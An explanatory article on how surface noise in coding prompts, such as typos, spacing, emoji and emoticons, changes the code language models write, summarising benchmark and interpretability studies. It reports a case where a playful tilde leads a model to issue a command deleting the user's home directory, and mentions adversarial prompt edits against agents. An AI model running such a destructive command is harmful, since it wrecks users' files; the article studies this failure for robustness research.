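# How typos, formatting, emoji and emoticons in a prompt change the code that language models write

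## What counts as surface noise in a coding request

A large language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and produces words likely to come next. After training on enough source code, it can continue a description of a program with the program itself, and coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot rely on this ability. People now ask these assistants in everyday English for functions, database queries and shell commands (typed instructions that an operating system carries out directly). They write much as they would to a colleague, with misspellings, odd line breaks, a thumbs-up or a smiley. None of this is meant to change the task, but it sometimes changes the code that the assistant writes.

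Researchers disagree about how often surface noise makes a model's code worse and how much it matters. Some studies find large losses and others almost none, partly because they altered prompts in different ways. Some only added typos, while others also removed words that carried part of the task.

### From a request to a tested program

A prompt is everything the model receives, including the request, any existing code, earlier conversation and standing instructions. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, short strings of characters that may be a word, part of a word or a run of spaces. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the model reaches a stopping point. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* that such a model doesn't need to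 be given the programming language's grammar, because it learns it from its training data. No separate step sorts the request into instructions and decoration, so a semicolon that ends a line of code and one that forms part of a winking emoticon arrive in the same stream of tokens. A user in a chat window can check the result before running it, but an agent, meaning a model connected to tools that act on a computer, may run the command at once.

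Researchers mostly check whether generated code is right by running it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each prompt gives the opening line of a function and a short English description (a docstring), and the model writes the rest. An average of 7.7 unit tests per problem then call the function with known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Comparing the generated text with a reference solution would work poorly because many different programs can do the same job.

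Austin and colleagues published MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) in the same year. It has 974 short Python tasks, usually one sentence each, and the prompt includes three tests, which also show what to name the function. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) worried that models had already seen such problems in training, so for *LiveCodeBench* they collected newer ones from programming contests. They recorded the date of each problem so that evaluators can use only those that appeared after a model's training data ends. Contest problems come with long statements and worked examples, and LiveCodeBench has about 17 tests for each. All three benchmarks use Python, so anyone studying shell commands needs another way to check the output.

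The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems for which a single generated program passes all the tests. Because one attempt can be lucky, Chen and colleagues generated n programs per problem (200 in their case), counted the c programs that passed, and averaged c/n over the problems. This is the k = 1 case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, which they estimate for each problem as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They show three HumanEval problems that their model solved with probabilities 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A benchmark of just those three would give a pass@1 of about 36%, which isn't close to the model's chance of success on any of them.

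Tests have blind spots too. Jain and colleagues note that when other researchers added tests to HumanEval, some scores fell by up to 8%.

### Five kinds of noise

Surface noise is any feature of a message that a human reader would not take as part of the task. Here is one request in a clean version and five noisy ones.

| Kind | The request |
|---|---|
| Clean | Write a Python function that returns the largest even number in a list. |
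| Misspelling | Write a Pyhton function that retruns the largest even number in a list. |
| Spacing and layout | Write a Python func tion that returns the largest even number ina list. |
| Emoji | Write a Python function that returns the largest even number in a list 🙏 |
| Emoticon | Write a Python function that returns the largest even number in a list :-) |
| Tone | heyyy could you pleease write a Python function that returns the largest even number in a list, thanks so much!! |

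Misspellings include typing errors (hitting a neighbouring key, or swapping, dropping or doubling letters), stray capitals and small grammatical errors. Spacing and layout cover extra or missing spaces, oddly placed line breaks, tabs instead of spaces, and the punctuation and markup that structure a longer prompt.

Emoji and emoticons serve the same social purpose, but computers represent them differently. An emoji is a pictorial character with its own Unicode code point, and it rarely has any meaning in program syntax. An emoticon is a face or tone mark built from ordinary keyboard characters, such as `:-)` or a closing tilde, although some styles add other Unicode characters. Programming languages use those same keyboard characters. `XD` is a valid variable name, and `~` on a Unix system stands for the user's home directory. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *False Friends in the Shell*,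 started from a public collection of about 62,000 emoticons and kept 20,522, roughly a third, whose characters overlap with the syntax of four common languages. They also surveyed 60 professional developers, of whom 14 said they use emoticons when they code with a language model, but only two do so daily.

Tone is the hardest kind of surface noise to separate from the content of a request, because greetings, thanks, slang and pleading consist of whole words, which can carry requirements. "Thanks so much" adds no requirement, but a sensible programmer might take a chatty phrase like "just something quick and dirty lol" as permission to skip the error handling.

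### Where noise ends and a different task begins

A change to a coding request is surface noise if a competent person would still write the same program after reading the changed message. Researchers call a deliberate, controlled change to a prompt a perturbation, and they call it meaning-preserving if it passes this test. One way to make the test more exact is to consider the set of all programs that would correctly answer the message. A typo doesn't change this set. Removing a requirement enlarges it, because programs that used to break the requirement become acceptable, and changing a requirement produces a different set.

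Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, damaged benchmark prompts with both surface noise and changes in meaning. One MBPP task is to "sort a given matrix in ascending order according to the sum of its rows". Misspelling "ascending" as "ascdcending" is surface noise. Replacing "sort" with "arrange" and "sum" with "total" makes the request vaguer. Deleting "in ascending order" removes a constraint, so a program that sorts the rows in descending order fits the description but fails the tests.

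That last example is fairly mild, since most programmers would sort in ascending order without being told. A contest problem in the same study loses more information. The original task is to find the smallest possible sum of an array of distinct positive integers in which no two add up to a given number. The damaged version omits "distinct positive", which allows negative numbers, so there is no smallest sum. The reader can infer the intended task only from the worked examples, which Akli and colleagues left in place.

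On HumanEval, typos and formatting errors lowered GPT-5-mini's pass@1 from 96.3% to 93.3%, while vague wording lowered it to 89.0% and a missing constraint to 86.6%. Grouping all these changes as noise would make typos seem responsible for losses that come mostly from missing information. The figure for vague wording may overstate the effect of vagueness, because some of those rewrites also renamed the function (`intersperse` became `place_between`), while Akli and colleagues left the tests unchanged. If the tests look for the old name, a correct program under the new one fails.

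Clean prompts can also be unclear. Austin and colleagues found ambiguous tasks in MBPP, such as counting "the number of squares in a rectangle", and edited a subset by hand to remove ambiguities, odd function signatures and misleading tests. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, their model solved 63% with the original wording and tests and 79% with the edited ones. The request in the table above doesn't specify what to return when the list contains no even number. Two runs on the same prompt could reasonably handle that case differently, and a careless experimenter could wrongly attribute such a difference to an emoticon.

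Some cases are hard to place:

- **A typo inside a function name.** Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, an early collection of perturbed coding prompts, include `finf_char_long` as a slip for `find_char_long`. A human might keep the odd name or repair it, and either choice breaks the program if the tests call the function by the other name. The typo is harmless noise only if the experimenter makes the same change everywhere the name appears, tests included. (Misspelled names are ordinary enough. The original HumanEval prompt for `intersperse` has a parameter called `delimeter`.)
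- **A lost minus sign.** Take "return -1 if the item is missing" and drop one character. The edit is smaller than most typos, and yet anyone who follows the new sentence writes a different function. A careful reader might suspect a slip and ask, but could not be sure. The number of changed characters is therefore a bad guide to whether the task has changed.
- **A synonym that is wrong in context.** An automatic tool in ReCode replaced "string" with "chain". The two words can be close in everyday English, but in programming a string is a piece of text and a chain isn't. Such accidents are common with automatic synonyms: when Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NLPerturbator*, checked theirs by hand, they judged only 21.3% of those on HumanEval natural.
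- **A tilde after a file name.** Some text editors save a backup copy under the original name plus a tilde. "Delete notes.txt~" could then be a friendly request to delete the file or a literal request to delete its backup, and a human reader has no way to tell which. In "delete notes.txt, thanks~" the same mark is plainly tone.

As the tilde shows, whether a character is noise depends on how the request uses it. An emoji added after a request is decoration, but the one in "make the bot reply with 👍" specifies what the bot should send.

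### A worse program, or noise in the output

Noise may lead a model to write a worse program even when it doesn't change what the request means. Chen and colleagues give an example in *NLPerturbator* with StarCoder, an open code model, on a HumanEval problem that asks for the number of distinct characters in a string regardless of case. Given the original prompt, the model writes code that converts the string to lower case before counting. When the word "it" is accidentally doubled in the description, the model omits the conversion, so "A" and "a" count as two characters. Nothing in the faulty line shows that the extra "it" played a part. An experimenter needs tests to detect the error and a control prompt (the same request without the noise, under the same conditions) to connect it with the noise. Even then, a single pair of outputs could differ by chance.

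The other possibility is that the noise gets into the output. The model may copy it, so that an emoji from the request turns up in a printed message or a misspelled word becomes a variable name. Copying is often harmless, and with a misspelled function name it may be what the tests require. It is more serious when the model interprets the noise as part of the instruction. In the opening example of *False Friends in the Shell*, a user ends a request to delete a temporary directory with a playful tilde, and the model issues a command that deletes the home directory instead. Jiang and colleagues call this emoticon semantic confusion. Because the command is valid, it raises no syntax error. This makes it a silent failure, meaning that the code runs but does something other than what the user asked.

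The two failures need different checks. Searching the output for the stray symbol catches copying but misses a command where the model replaced the user's `~` with `$HOME`. Pass rates and the confusion ratio that Jiang and colleagues report reflect both failures but don't distinguish between them. The confusion ratio counts every response that differs in function from the reference answer. Some of those responses may be mistakes that the emoticon didn't cause, and only a control prompt can show how many.

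### Early results on Codex and Copilot

Work on this question began with models that failed on most clean prompts. Codex, the OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues built HumanEval to test in 2021, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, and a version of it powered GitHub Copilot. In *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques* (2023), Mastropaolo, Pascarella and colleagues tested Copilot on 892 Java methods from open-source projects. They emptied each method, placed the first sentence of its documentation above it, and let Copilot fill in the body. They then repeated the test with a paraphrase of that sentence that one of them had written.

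Rewording the sentences changed the code for 408 of the 892 methods (46%), but didn't make it worse overall. With the original sentences, 112 methods passed their tests, compared with 122 with the reworded ones. Of the methods that passed at least once, 98 passed with both versions, 14 only with the original and 24 only with the rewording.

The abstract gives this effect on correctness as "±28%". The figure is the share of methods that Copilot solved with only one of the two wordings, out of those it solved with at least one (38 of 136). It is easy to misread as a drop, but the net change was a gain of ten methods (24 gained, 14 lost). That gain is weak evidence of an overall improvement, since 38 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in seven.

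The result is also weaker evidence about typos than later citations suggest. Among the 408 methods where the code changed, half of the new descriptions differed from the originals in more than 70% of their words, which makes them paraphrases rather than typos. Mastropaolo and colleagues also ran each description only once per setting, so their data cannot show how often Copilot would have returned different code for the same description. The model is also old, and its code failed the tests for about 73% of the methods even with the original descriptions. A model that close to its limits may switch between right and wrong answers after almost any change of wording, and its percentages don't predict the behavior of a system like GPT-5-mini, which solves nearly all of HumanEval.

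## How a typo or stray symbol changes the output

Mastropaolo and colleagues recorded only Copilot's inputs and outputs, so their results can't explain why a reworded sentence led to different code. Other researchers have studied open models, where they can read and edit the numbers computed between prompt and answer. They have tested how models piece split and misspelled words back together, but only for English words and not in coding tasks. For code, the closest evidence is a record of how uncertain a model was about each token it wrote. The usual explanation of how an emoticon ends up as shell syntax is inferred from outputs.

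### From characters to tokens

Most current models split text by byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. Developers start with a large body of text stored as single bytes, join the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token, and repeat. To split a new message, the software applies the same joins in the same order. A common word usually becomes one token and a rare string several.

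A misspelled word is a rare string. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "young" is one token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". The extra letter replaces the token for "young" with two that usually belong to other words. A stray space has a similar effect. The tokenizer never joins pieces across a space, so "func tion" can't produce the token for "function".

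| Text | Bytes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| young | 5 | young |
| youneg | 6 | you + neg |
| 🙏 | 4 (F0 9F 99 8F) | one to four, depending on the joins in the vocabulary |
| :-) | 3 (3A 2D 29) | one to three, depending on the joins in the vocabulary |

The thumbs-up emoji has the bytes F0 9F 91 8D, and the first two are the same as in the folded-hands emoji. If a vocabulary has no single token for the whole emoji, the model receives fragments that aren't characters. The `:-` in the emoticon `:-)` also occurs in the Python expression `[:-1]`, which drops the last item of a list, and the same token may appear in both.

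Splitting a prompt into unusual tokens does some harm even when every letter is right. Zheng and colleagues left the text of 20 general benchmarks unchanged but split it into tokens at random places. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal score, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1%. Splitting the text into single characters lowered scores further, but it raised Llama's accuracy at picking the right description of a piece of code from 68.6% to 82.9%. Unusual tokens alone are therefore unlikely to explain large losses from typos, at least in the stronger models.

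Those three models had all been trained to follow instructions. Models without that training did much worse, and produced text such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the models treating the oddly split prompt as misspelled text and continuing in the same style. If that carries over to code, a plain completion model would be more likely than a chat assistant to follow a sloppy comment with sloppy code, but they didn't test this.

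### Rebuilding the word

A model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 2 7B) that it updates layer by layer. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and then a feed-forward network transforms each vector separately.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, split words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts" for "cats". At each layer they checked which word in the vocabulary was closest to the vector of the last piece. Around layer 15, it was the original word more than 80% of the time. When they swapped, dropped or added a letter instead, it was the original word only about 40% of the time. Both changes break a word into pieces, so the difference probably comes from the wrong letters. When the closest word isn't the original, it may still be a related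 one, so the meaning isn't necessarily lost.

In the first two or three layers, the last piece of a split word draws heavily on the earlier pieces, but later layers use them very little. The feed-forward networks then add the whole word to the last piece's vector. Kaplan and colleagues tested this on words cut like "eat" and "ing" by deleting the updates that pointed to the whole word. Recovery of the whole word fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random updates changed little. When country names were cut in two, the model named the right capital 88% of the time. This fell to 74% when they deleted random updates and to 41% when they deleted the updates that carried the country's name.

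In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) found the same two stages in twelve models using activation patching, which copies numbers from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Llama 2 7B rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or", but rebuilds "error" badly from "err" and "or". Copying the output of a single early attention layer from good runs into bad ones moved the bad runs about halfway towards the word in the good run. Busigin and Pinter disagree with Kaplan and colleagues, who describe the feed-forward stage as retrieving a word from an internal lexicon. When Busigin and Pinter turned this stage up and down, the quality of the rebuilt word changed smoothly. This counts against a simple lookup, which would either find the word or not.

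How a word is split into tokens can greatly change what a model predicts next, even when the word is spelled correctly. Llama 2 7B continues "ad" + "vanced" much as it continues "advanced", with words like "technology". After "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun a new word ("draft", "diet"). A typo also changes the split, so two equally small typos could have very different effects.

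The number of misplaced letters matters too. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of long words, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", and gave the scrambled words to three Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. They then compared each scrambled word's vector with that of the original, using a score of 1 to mean the same direction. The score came close to 1 by the final layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were.

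Blanking out the surrounding words made almost no difference to these scores, which is surprising because people rely on context to read badly scrambled words. But Wei and colleagues measured only at the scrambled word, and these models process text from left to right. In "sort the lsit of numbers", the words "of numbers" can't affect the vectors for "lsit". They can help only at later tokens, which the scores don't cover.

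Tsuji and colleagues looked for neurons (single values inside the feed-forward networks) that specialise in typos. They gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the word, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They kept only definitions that a model could solve, then inserted one random letter or digit into the most important word. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the smallest Gemma 2 model (2 billion parameters) and to 95% for the largest (27 billion). Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most specifically to typos lowered the small model's accuracy on misspelled definitions further, to 73%, while switching off random neurons left it at 87%.

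Switching off the same neurons also cut accuracy on the clean definitions, from 100% to 84%, so they evidently help the model read correctly spelled text too, rather than only correcting typos. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disturbs. They conclude that neurons in the middle layers use the wider context to fix typos, but they infer this from earlier work on what those layers do. Wei and colleagues removed the context, so their evidence on this point is more direct, though narrower.

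Recovery pulls a string towards a familiar word, which is an important limit for coding requests. This helps with "retruns", but it can't be relied on when the typo spells another word, as with "form" for "from". It might even do harm when the odd spelling is the right one, like the `delimeter` parameter in HumanEval, which a model has to copy exactly. None of these experiments included such names.

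### One different token changes the rest

If recovery is incomplete, the probabilities of the next tokens shift. The probability of a program x₁ … x_T, given a prompt, is a product over its tokens:

P(x₁ … x_T | prompt) = ∏ₜ P(xₜ | prompt, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it. If the software always picks the most probable token, a small shift in probabilities has no effect until it reverses the order of the top two candidates, say from 51% against 49% to 49% against 51%. From that point on, the model is continuing a different program. Such close calls may be rare, but a long program has many tokens where one could occur. If noise had a 0.5% chance of changing each of 200 tokens, independently, about 63% of programs would change somewhere, though many of those would still be correct.

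*Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct has to order jobs, given a start time and a duration for each. With the original description, the model's code puts all the jobs into a queue sorted by duration. When random letters in the description are capitalized, the code instead simulates a clock and picks from the jobs whose start time has passed.

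The example illustrates divergence, but it doesn't show noise spoiling a good program, because both programs are flawed as printed. The first ignores the start times, and the second never removes a finished job from its list, so it runs forever. Liu and colleagues also sampled tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, as is common, so two runs on the same clean prompt could have differed just as much.

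Their larger experiment comes closer to showing where generation goes off course. They made seven kinds of change to the task descriptions of 210 problems from MHPP (Mostly Hard Python Problems) and 298 from BigCodeBench, a set of more practical tasks. The models either wrote code directly or wrote pseudocode first. At each token, Liu and colleagues measured uncertainty, using the spread of the probabilities and the gap between the top two. They also marked what they call structural anchors, points where the model commits itself to something:

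- the start of the code block
- the first mention, in the pseudocode, of a name that the code uses at least twice
- the first keyword in the code that sets its structure, such as `def` or `for`

When the models wrote code directly, uncertainty usually first jumped within the first tenth of the output. With pseudocode, the first jump came later on average, often near the start of the code or the first structural keyword. Liu and colleagues argue that noise destabilizes the model at these points, but their own test gives little support for this. The distance from the first jump to these points did not differ significantly between clean and altered prompts for any of the seven changes (random capitals came closest, at p = 0.055). Models seem to be uncertain at these points with or without typos. A typo might still change a close decision there, but the data don't show that it does.

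They also sorted the altered outputs by whether the reasoning grew longer, branched into inconsistent plans, or became simpler. Branching looked the most harmful, and they associate it with swapped and replaced letters. But these patterns account for less than 1% of the variation in whether a program passed (Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.094). They had planned to test whether the pattern depends on the kind of noise, but the test they report relates the pattern to success or failure, so the link between typos and branching comes from their reading of the outputs.

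### Whether writing out the steps helps

Writing pseudocode first might let a model restate a garbled request correctly, but the extra tokens also give it more chances to make mistakes. On clean prompts, Liu and colleagues found no consistent effect. Pseudocode raised DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's pass@1 on BigCodeBench from 7.4% to 10.4%, but lowered GPT-5 mini's on MHPP from 55.2% to 49.0%. Across all the paired results, the difference was far from significant (p = 0.705), although the researchers treat the mixed results as grounds for rejecting the hypothesis of no difference.

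The effect of altering a prompt depends on the kind of alteration. The table gives the average size of the relative change in pass rate that Liu and colleagues report for six of the seven kinds.

| Change to the description | Code only | Pseudocode first |
|---|---|---|
| Random capitals | 9.7% | 12.7% |
| Swapped letters | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| Replaced letters | 14.5% | 19.7% |
| Changed word endings | 10.1% | 22.1% |
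| Added synonyms | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| Translation into another language and back | 10.3% | 6.4% |

Pseudocode made the results less stable under typos and grammatical slips, and more stable under the two kinds of rewording. But these averages count a gain the same as a loss. The pass rates were also very low. DeepSeek-Coder solved about 22 of the 298 BigCodeBench problems without pseudocode, so one problem gained or lost changes its result by more than 4%. The two models in this comparison have about 7 billion parameters each and wrote pseudocode because they were prompted to. Larger models trained in long reasoning may behave differently.

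### Symbols with two readings

Emoticons raise a different problem from typos. A misspelled word has a correct form for the model to recover, but symbols used in both chat and the shell, such as the tilde, are already correct.

| Symbol | In a chat message | In a shell command |
|---|---|---|
| `~` | a friendly, drawn-out tone | the user's home directory |
| `*` | emphasis, or an action such as \*waves\* | any file name |
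| `>` | a quotation, or part of a face such as `>_<` | write the output to a file, replacing its contents |
| `\|` | the mouth in `:\|` | pass the output to another command |
| `!` | enthusiasm | repeat an earlier command, or "not" |

A shell interprets symbols by fixed rules, many of which depend on position. A tilde, for instance, has a special meaning at the start of a word but not at the end. `rm *.tmp` deletes the temporary files, whereas `rm * .tmp`, with one extra space, deletes nearly everything in the directory. A language model has no such rules for the user's message and relies on probabilities learned from chat and code, which shift with the surrounding text. A tilde after "thanks" probably conveys tone, but in "delete the temp folder ~" it stands alone where a path could go. The space before it may also matter, since many tokenizers attach a space to the piece that follows, which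 can make " ~" and "~" different tokens.

This account is plausible, but the interpretability studies above traced ordinary words, not punctuation. The confusion ratio of Jiang and colleagues measures only outputs, so it can't show whether the account is correct. A model that deletes the home directory may have treated the tilde as a path, or it may have chosen the wrong folder because the request didn't name one. A control prompt would help distinguish these explanations, and activation patching could go further. A researcher could run the request once with a tilde and once with a full stop, copy the vector of that final symbol from one run into the other at each layer, and see at which layers this changes the command.

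## Making noisy prompts that keep their meaning

Any test of surface noise needs a clean prompt and a noisy version that still describes the same program. Benchmarks supply the clean prompts and unit tests, but researchers have to make the noisy versions. If a careless edit changes a prompt's meaning, the pass rate can drop for that reason and not because of the noise. For example, a tool that drops small words might turn "remove the item after x" into "remove the item x". A model that follows the new instruction correctly will then fail the tests.

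NLPerturbator, a program that adds noise to HumanEval and MBPP prompts, illustrates most of the choices involved in making noisy prompts. Chen and colleagues described it in 2024. Chen, the first author, lists a later version in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*, but the figures below come from the 2024 version.

### Choosing which mistakes to imitate

Two members of the NLPerturbator team listed 25 possible changes to prompts, drawing on 43 papers about the robustness of language models and on their own use of coding models. The team then asked programmers and researchers whether each change could occur in a real coding request. After excluding five people who had never generated code with a language model, the team had 52 valid responses. It kept the 18 categories for which "yes" was the most common answer.

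| Type of change | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | space outside a word, space inside a word, repeated short word, repeated letter | extra synonym, web address, stray question |
| Deletion | letter, preposition, determiner such as "the", space | none |
| Editing | neighbouring key, stray capital, verb ending, active or passive voice, word class, synonym | random character, as in "func!ion" |
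| Swap | neighbouring letters, neighbouring words | three ways of scrambling a word's letters |
| Rephrasing | reworded sentence, statement turned into a question | none |

More than 70% of the respondents rejected random characters and scrambled letters, although earlier robustness studies had used them. Scrambles like Wei and colleagues' "relatinioshp" are a reasonable way to study how a model rebuilds a word, but few people would type them. Repeated words (such as the doubled "it" in the study's opening example) and swapped neighbouring words were barely accepted, with 50% of the votes each.

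The survey also shaped the rules. One respondent said that people type short words like "to" twice, so NLPerturbator repeats only words of up to three letters. Another thought people were more likely to drop letters from long words, and the program doesn't delete letters from very short ones. Because 45 of the 52 respondents expected several kinds of mistake in one prompt, Chen and colleagues added the three combinations that respondents named most often, each of which pairs a neighbouring-key typo with another mistake.

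A survey like this can filter out noise that nobody would produce, but it can't determine the right proportion of each kind, because respondents judged whether a mistake could happen, not how often it does. Synonyms got the most support, at 96.2%, though choosing one word over another isn't a mistake.

Unrealistic noise can be useful too. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) separates operational robustness, which concerns ordinary variation in use, from adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attempts to make the model fail. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) argues for testing rare perturbations as well as frequent ones, to find vulnerabilities. That makes sense for an agent that reads messages from strangers, because an attacker can choose the one edit that works.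 A developer who wants to know how ordinary typing mistakes affect the generated code needs the frequent kind, and averaging results from both kinds wouldn't show the effect of ordinary mistakes or the vulnerability to attack.

### Rules, language models and real messages

NLPerturbator makes most of its changes by rule. For a neighbouring-key typo, it picks a random lowercase letter and replaces it with one beside it on a QWERTY keyboard. Rules take little compute and are easy to repeat exactly. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a library of 68 perturbations in which the rule-based ones always give the same output for the same text, settings and random seed. Each call makes one change, and users chain calls to combine changes. The order of the calls can matter. For example, capitalizing each word of "hello world" and then joining the words gives "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives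 a different string.

A rule that picks letters at random ignores meaning, so it is as likely to alter a word that states a requirement as any other word. A language model can take meaning into account when choosing what to change. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tells a model to write spelling, naming and configuration errors in the voice of the task's original author, and to make each error recoverable without changing the true answer. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, used a keyboard-typo rule for misspellings but asked a large Qwen model to rephrase whole problems, with instructions to leave variable names and examples alone and preserve every constraint.

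Such instructions help, but the model may not follow them, and running the same request again may give a different result. The model may also change the prompt far more than the experimenter wanted. Yang and colleagues' paraphrases of MBPP tasks took an average of 5.5 character edits for every character in the original, because the model made them much longer. When a sentence grows into a paragraph, the added text may introduce a new requirement or a helpful hint, and the prompt no longer resembles the hurried message that the test was supposed to imitate.

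The third option is to collect noisy prompts from users. Real messages to coding assistants contain the mistakes people actually make, where they make them, often several at once. But they come without a clean version and rarely have tests, so the experimenter has to write a corrected prompt, a reference solution and tests, and may have to guess what the user wanted. Many of the messages will also be underspecified, so a bad answer may have little to do with the noise.

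A compromise is to collect only the noise and insert it into benchmark prompts. Jiang and colleagues partly did this by taking their emoticons from a public collection instead of inventing them. Misspellings could be collected in a similar way from a record of what people typed and how they corrected it. The individual misspellings would then be realistic, but the experimenter would still decide where they go and how many appear together.

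### What the readers caught

Two members of the NLPerturbator team read every altered prompt, about 12,400 in all. These came from applying 21 kinds of change (the 18 categories and three combinations) to 164 HumanEval problems and 427 from MBPP. The readers called a change effective if it was of the intended kind and fell in the English part of the prompt, and natural if the result looked like something a person might write. Their agreement before discussion was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

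On average, they judged 94.0% of the HumanEval prompts effective and 86.6% natural. For MBPP, the averages were 96.7% and 91.8%. Some categories scored very poorly.

| Change | HumanEval: effective | HumanEval: natural | MBPP: effective | MBPP: natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space outside a word | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Neighbouring key | 97.0% | 90.9% | 99.8% | 94.6% |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 97.6% | 68.3% | 98.1% | 76.4% |
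| Synonym | 87.8% | 21.3% | 73.5% | 41.2% |
| Reworded sentence | 51.2% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Statement turned into a question | 97.6% | 60.4% | 96.7% | 94.2% |

The synonym rule looks words up in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. In a prompt about odd numbers, it replaced "odd" with "queer". The two words are synonyms when "odd" means strange, but the change made it unclear which numbers to use. The readers put "odd" back and changed "product" to "multiplication" instead. In another prompt, the rule for swapping neighbouring words treated "non-prime" as two words and swapped "non" with "identify". The paraphrasing tool sometimes changed too little, removing only a "the" and a full stop.

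Chen and colleagues manually repaired every prompt that failed on either count, and named the results HumanEval-R and MBPP-R. Most automatic noise is checked less carefully, but neither label directly measures whether the task is still the same. "Remove the item x" would pass on both, because it is a real case of a dropped preposition and reads naturally. The readers may have noticed and fixed such cases, but a high naturalness rating doesn't show that they did.

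### What the repaired prompts did to six models

Chen and colleagues gave the repaired prompts to six open code models from 2023 or earlier: InCoder, Code Llama, CodeGeeX2, CodeGen2.5, StarCoder and WizardCoder. StarCoder has 15.5 billion parameters and the others have 6 or 7 billion. Each model wrote 15 programs per prompt. The table gives pass@1 averaged over the six models.

| Prompts | HumanEval | MBPP |
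|---|---|---|
| Clean | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| All kinds of change, averaged | 30.9% | 46.2% |
| Space inside a word | 30.0% | 46.6% |
| Neighbouring key | 30.1% | 45.7% |
| Repeated short word | 31.0% | 47.0% |
| Stray capital | 31.5% | 47.1% |
| Statement turned into a question | 30.3% | 44.2% |
| Synonym (recalculated from the six models' scores) | 31.2% | 46.3% |

The average loss is about one percentage point on each benchmark, or roughly 3% of the clean score on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP. The abstract reports a larger decrease of "4.8% to 6.1% on average", but those are the relative drops on the two benchmarks for a single category, statements turned into questions. Quoting them as the average effect of noise overstates it by more than half on HumanEval and about threefold on MBPP. The abstract's "up to 21.2%" is InCoder's relative drop on MBPP in the same category, where its score fell about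 four points, from 19.7% to 15.6%.

Ordinary polite phrasing such as "Can you write a function" caused errors in models that had mostly learned to continue code, though it isn't a typing mistake either. In one MBPP task, to check whether a number's parity is odd, WizardCoder answered the original prompt correctly. When the prompt began with "Can you write" instead of "Write", its code returned True for even numbers.

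The averages for synonyms in the study's table must also be wrong. The table gives 18.3% and 27.7%, which would mean that synonyms cut the models' clean scores by over 40%, but the six scores in the two columns average 31.2% and 46.3% respectively. The overall averages are unaffected, since averaging the six models' own averages gives the same results.

Noise lowers scores on HumanEval and MBPP by nearly the same number of percentage points. The relative loss is larger on HumanEval mostly because its score without noise is lower. Chen and colleagues instead suggest that noise does more harm on HumanEval because its descriptions are longer, averaging 47 words against 18 for MBPP.

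StarCoder scored 33.9% on HumanEval both with the clean prompts and with repeated words. If the second "it" in the "it it" example really made StarCoder worse at counting distinct characters, it must have done better on other problems to make up for it. Tran found similar cancellation on multiple-choice science questions, where swapping easily confused words changed about fifty of each model's answers but left its accuracy almost unchanged. Because overall scores can hide such changes, it's worth keeping the result for every pair.

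### Measuring the dose

Studies of typos are hard to compare unless they report how many typos they added. NLPerturbator calculates the number of changes by multiplying the number of places where a change could go by a preset frequency, and always makes at least one. This minimum affects short prompts more. The average description has 88 characters in MBPP and 232 in HumanEval, so one typo per description is more than two and a half times as dense in MBPP.

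*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) instead gives each eligible token a set probability of getting a typo, so the number of typos varies by chance. With 40 eligible tokens and a probability of 5%, the average is two typos per prompt, but about 13% of prompts get none. These clean prompts will dilute the noisy group unless the experimenter removes them or reports them separately.

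These settings describe the tool, so measuring the finished prompts gives a fairer comparison between studies. Yang and colleagues use three measures of the prompts. In the formulas below, x is the clean prompt and x′ is the noisy one.

- The character-edit ratio is d(x, x′) / |x|. Here d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, and |x| is the number of characters in the clean prompt.
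- The share of words changed is the number of altered words divided by the number of words in the clean prompt.
- Embedding similarity is u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), the cosine of the angle between two vectors, u for the clean prompt and v for the noisy one. A separate model computes the vectors, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar ones.

The request "Write a Python function that returns the largest even number in a list." has 13 words and 71 characters, including spaces and the full stop. The table compares two typos with a substitution that reverses the task.

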